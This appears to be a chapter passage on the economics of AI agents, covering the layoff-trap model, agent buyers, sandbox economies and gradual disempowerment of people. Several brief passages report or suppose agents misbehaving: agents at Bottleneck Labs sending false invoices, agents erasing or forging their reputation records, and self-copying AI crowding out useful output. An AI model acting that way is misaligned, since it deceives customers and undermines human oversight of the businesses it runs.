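Most businesses don't use AI yet, and very few let it run them. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which bases the estimate on Census Bureau survey figures. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), and just over 21% in the second quarter, according to TechInformed.

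Large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the survey used to cover only AI that helped produce goods or services and now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

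The survey doesn't show how many companies are run by agents, because it counts a bakery that writes its newsletter with a chatbot the same as a company with no staff. A reliable count may not exist. The trials described earlier involved a few dozen agent-run businesses, and platforms such as Polsia may have started many more. Economic models and forecasts are therefore needed to estimate what would happen if there were millions.

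### The layoff trap

A company that replaces an employee with AI saves her wages, but she then has less to spend, so other companies lose some of their sales to her. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem with n identical firms that share a market. A worker costs w, and AI does the same work for c. Workers spend a share m of their income on the firms' products. When a worker loses her job, new work or benefits replace a share r of her pay.

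Each replaced worker therefore costs the firms m(1 − r)w in sales between them, and each firm bears only 1/n of that. In the simplest version of the model, firms fall into a trap when

m(1 − r)w / n < w − c < m(1 − r)w

The middle term is the saving from replacing one worker. It is larger than the loss to the firm that replaces her, but smaller than the combined loss to all the firms.

Suppose ten firms pay each worker $100 a day, and an agent that can replace a worker costs $60 a day. Workers spend 80% of their income at these firms, and those who are replaced make up a quarter of their lost pay from other income. Each replacement then cuts the firms' combined sales by $60 a day (0.8 × 0.75 × $100), or $6 per firm.

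| Who replaces a worker | This firm saves | This firm loses in sales | Change in its daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only this firm | $40 | $6 | +$34 |
| Only the other nine | $0 | $54 | −$54 |
| All ten | $40 | $60 | −$20 |

This firm is $34 a day better off replacing its worker, whatever the other nine do. When every firm does so, each firm ends up $20 worse off and each worker loses $75. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because a firm that keeps its worker still loses sales when the others replace theirs.

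A firm with no competitors would keep its worker, because replacing the worker would save $40 but lose the whole $60. Two firms are enough for the trap, since each would save $40 by replacing its own worker and lose only $30. Agents make it cheap to open competing firms, and with more firms, each bears a smaller share of the loss.

The model doesn't depend on whether a person runs the firm. In the earlier comparison of translation bureaus, the bureau with a human director and a staff of agents had already eliminated four-fifths of the wages. A new agent-run firm has no employees to dismiss, but it can take customers from a bureau that employs people.

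In this simple form, the trap also depends on AI being only moderately cheaper than people. If the agent cost $10 a day instead of $60, each firm would save $90 and lose $60, so the owners would all gain by replacing everyone, though the workers would still lose as much as before. The translation bureau is closer to this case, because its agent does for $10 the work that costs $80 with a translator.

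Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas get a broader result by adding a cost of integrating AI, which rises as firms automate harder tasks. Owners would then benefit from some automation, but competition would lead firms to automate more than is best for owners. Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their pay in the sector, and other income replaces 30% of the pay they lose. In a market with many firms, they would then automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their joint profit, provided integration costs enough to stop them from automating everything.

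AI that produces more per task makes matters worse in this model. Each firm automates to take customers from the others, and those gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

#### Which policies change the incentive

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six policies and found that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the firms' incentive. In the example, the right tax is $54 a day for each replaced worker, which is the loss that replacing the worker imposes on the other nine firms.

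| Policy | One firm's gain from replacing a worker | Each firm's loss if all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| None | $34 | $20 |
| Basic income for everyone | $34 | $20 |
| 30% tax on profits | $23.80 | $14 |
| Retraining that raises replaced pay from 25% to 40% | $35.20 | $8 |
| $54 tax on each replacement | −$20 | No firm replaces anyone |

A basic income raises a firm's sales whether or not the firm replaces its workers, so it doesn't affect the decision to replace them. A profit tax reduces the gain from replacing workers but doesn't eliminate it. Retraining reduces the harm because it leaves dismissed workers with more to spend. If other income replaced half of the workers' lost pay, the owners in this example would no longer lose money, but each worker would still lose $50 a day.

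The other two policies are giving workers a share of profits and letting firms agree to automate less. Sharing profits helps a little, since workers spend some of the money with these firms. An agreement would probably collapse, because each firm gains $34 by breaking it and the others can't easily see how much it has automated.

Once AI is so cheap that full automation maximises profits, the automation tax has nothing left to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then favour a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

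An automation tax would be hard to apply to a company that never had employees. One suggestion is that tax offices could use payroll records and audits of what firms buy. But a company started by an agent would have no past payroll to compare with, so somebody would have to estimate how many people it would otherwise have hired. If the tax covered only dismissals, it would favour such newcomers over firms that still employ people. Firms could also move their automated work abroad.

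### Whether the lost spending comes back

The standard objection is that money saved on wages doesn't disappear. When a $10 agent replaces an $80 translator, either the customer or the owner has the other $70. If competition lowers the price, customers can spend the savings at restaurants or hair salons, which can then hire people. If the owner keeps the money, he can spend it or lend it to somebody who will.

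Prices fall in the model because each firm makes as much as before and has to sell it to customers with less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the result in dollars. When they consider more productive AI, they acknowledge that this measure understates what customers gain from lower prices.

They also reply that owners spend less of any extra income on ordinary goods than workers do, and a firm that makes cheap furniture can't quickly switch to building yachts for them. Owners save more instead, which would normally push interest rates down until other people borrowed the money and spent it. They concede that if this worked perfectly, the objection would be right and there would be no case for the tax.

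So the argument holds only if something blocks the adjustment. Interest rates might already be close to zero, for example, or dismissed workers might be unable to borrow against their future pay. The second is common, since few banks lend to people who have just lost their jobs. There is some historical evidence for both sides, since new kinds of work have largely made up for the jobs lost to past automation, but many of the workers who lost those jobs earned less for years.

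Layoffs are still far too few to test the model. Employers have attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally dismiss more than a million people a month. The total leaves out people whom companies never hired because an agent did the work, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway.

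Lichtenberg compares the same total with 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. This supports the idea that spending on AI creates work, but a dismissed graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and construction jobs end when the building is finished.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs thinks larger job cuts are only delayed, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. The bank estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11. Companies have tended to save such layoffs for recessions, Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. A recession would be a bad time for layoffs, because spending would already be weak and interest rates might have little room to fall.

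Workers who lose their jobs to AI also take about five weeks longer to find new ones, with the worst effects among those aged 35 and over, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). For someone who earns $100 per working day, five weeks without work means $2,500 in lost pay, or about a tenth of a year's earnings. The loss is modest if the next job pays as well as the last, but a lower wage could cost them far more.

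Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. They expect the problem to be worst in industries with many small firms, such as customer support. A recession would also reduce both profits and jobs, so researchers would need to compare these industries with ones that use little AI to tell the two causes apart.

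### When agents also do the buying

In the layoff model, the customers are people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers what could change if agents bought things as well as sold them. The chapter surveys theories and open questions, so most of what follows is possible rather than predicted.

An agent that shops for someone may misjudge what that person wants. If thousands of agents make unrelated mistakes, the errors mostly cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But if the agents share a bias towards one marketplace, or sellers learn to manipulate them, prices will reflect the bias or manipulation instead.

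Hadfield and Koh cite an extreme model by Ely and Szentes, in which AI can make either goods for people or more copies of itself. If nobody can tell useful machines from ones that copy themselves too readily, the second kind takes over and people's consumption falls to zero. Real companies would have to pay for the chips and electricity that the copies use, so somebody would probably notice the excess copying.

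Agents could also allow companies to grow larger. Human firms stop growing partly because managers can't pass on everything they know and some employees avoid work. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can design them not to shirk. If a firm also uses data from each job to improve its agents, its costs fall as it grows. In one model that Hadfield and Koh discuss, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries.

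Such a change would weaken the layoff trap, since a single dominant firm would bear most of the lost spending itself. It would also weaken price competition, so customers might receive little of the saving from agents.

Hadfield and Koh add that markets need institutions to keep track of who is trading. They discuss registering each agent to a person who answers for it, or giving agents assets that a court could seize. They also suggest something like occupational licences for agents in law, finance and critical infrastructure.

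Reputation systems are harder to set up. A record of past conduct helps buyers avoid cheats, but an agent might erase or forge its own. Even if records were accurate and permanent, buyers might all choose the few agents with long histories and never try a better new one.

#### What a permeable boundary means

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how easily problems among AI agents could spread to the human economy. They call linked markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its boundary is permeable to the extent that events inside can affect the human economy and events outside can affect the agents.

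Suppose an agent-run translation bureau buys proofreading from another agent-run firm and pays in a digital currency that only agents use. If the bureau's agent can exchange dollars for this currency without limit, a faulty trading strategy could empty the bureau's bank account within minutes, and the courier who delivers its documents might not get paid. If the bank limited these exchanges to $1,000 a day, the damage would be much smaller and a person would have time to notice.

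Tomašev and colleagues discuss separate currencies for this reason, but they acknowledge that sealing the agents off completely would make their economy useless. The bureau has to sell translations to people and pay for advertising, both in ordinary money.

So far, hardly any boundary separates agents' trade from the rest of the economy. The businesses in MMM-Bench used US bank accounts, Stripe and Google Ads, like any other small company. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents' trade to keep developing this way unless somebody designs an alternative. That would be hard, because no single company or government controls how open the boundary is.

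The risk Hadfield and Koh have in mind resembles the "flash crash" of 2010. By their account, the crash wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse. Share prices recovered quickly, but an ordinary business might not recover if its agent spent 15 minutes cancelling contracts with suppliers. The danger is greater if many firms run on the same model.

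### Companies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Companies that needed people less would have less reason to serve them, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

A translation bureau that employs people has to keep them willing to work there. Its translators can strike, leave for a competitor or refuse to falsify a document, and its director can reject a profitable plan because it is unethical. An agent may refuse too, but the owner can replace it with a model that complies, which is easier than replacing a whole staff.

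The bureau still needs customers, but if most of its orders eventually come from other agent-run firms, each sending a thousand documents at a time, it has little reason to keep serving a woman with one birth certificate. Those firms may serve people themselves, but each additional firm between those people and the bureau reduces their influence on it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change, because firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for agents, which adds to the pressure. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would leave companies with fewer skilled people to hire.

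They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 the economy produces, and output then grows tenfold. If workers' share falls to 10%, they earn $100. They are richer than before but have much less influence over what companies make, which is relative disempowerment. If their share falls to 3%, they earn only $30, and companies may outbid them for land and energy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

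#### What owners, voters and courts can still do

People have other sources of power over companies besides wages. Shareholders can replace an agent or close the business, as staff at Bottleneck Labs did when their agents sent false invoices. Profits also go to people, who want things like houses and holidays, so companies would still have human demand to meet.

But those would be the owners' wishes, and a dismissed translator who owns no shares gains nothing from shareholders' right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably on investments or government payments, but count this as relative disempowerment if people's influence keeps shrinking. An ownerless company, if the law allowed one, would have no shareholders to restrain it.

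The competitive pressure to remove people may be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, at least where speed doesn't matter, because a director adds little to the cost of each job at a large firm. But a director can't follow every job closely at a firm that size, so the firm could keep its director and still lose most of the human control over its work.

Voters can tax companies, require a responsible person or ban some businesses. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens, and that rich companies would lobby it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people organising against the change, as they often have when technology threatened them. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, though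 opposition can also fail or come too late.

Courts can seize a company's assets or order it to close, whether or not it needs workers. They have less power over a company with no assets to seize, and they can do little about one that stops serving ordinary people. A bureau that stops accepting small jobs, such as a single birth certificate, has usually broken no law.

For now, these replies are stronger than the argument for disempowerment. The agent-run companies in the trials depended on people for money, accounts and customers, and people could stop them at any time. The next table lists signs of whether this was changing.

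| What to watch | Evidence for disempowerment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | It falls for years while output grows | It stays near 60%, or other income makes up the loss |
| Customers of agent-run firms | Mostly other agent-run firms | Mostly people |
| Owners of profitable agent-run firms | They ignore complaints | They stop or replace agents that do harm |
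| New company laws | They allow companies with no responsible person | They require one and enforce the rule |
| Court judgments against agent-run firms | Victims can't collect | Victims usually collect |

Delaware's draft law provides some evidence for each side, because it would require a company to have one human but keep many of its records from the public.

Nobody has yet tested how the owner of a profitable agent-run company would behave. Bottleneck Labs' agents had sold nothing, so stopping them cost the company no income. An owner whose agent earned $10,000 a month by sending strangers misleading invoices would have a much stronger reason to leave it running.
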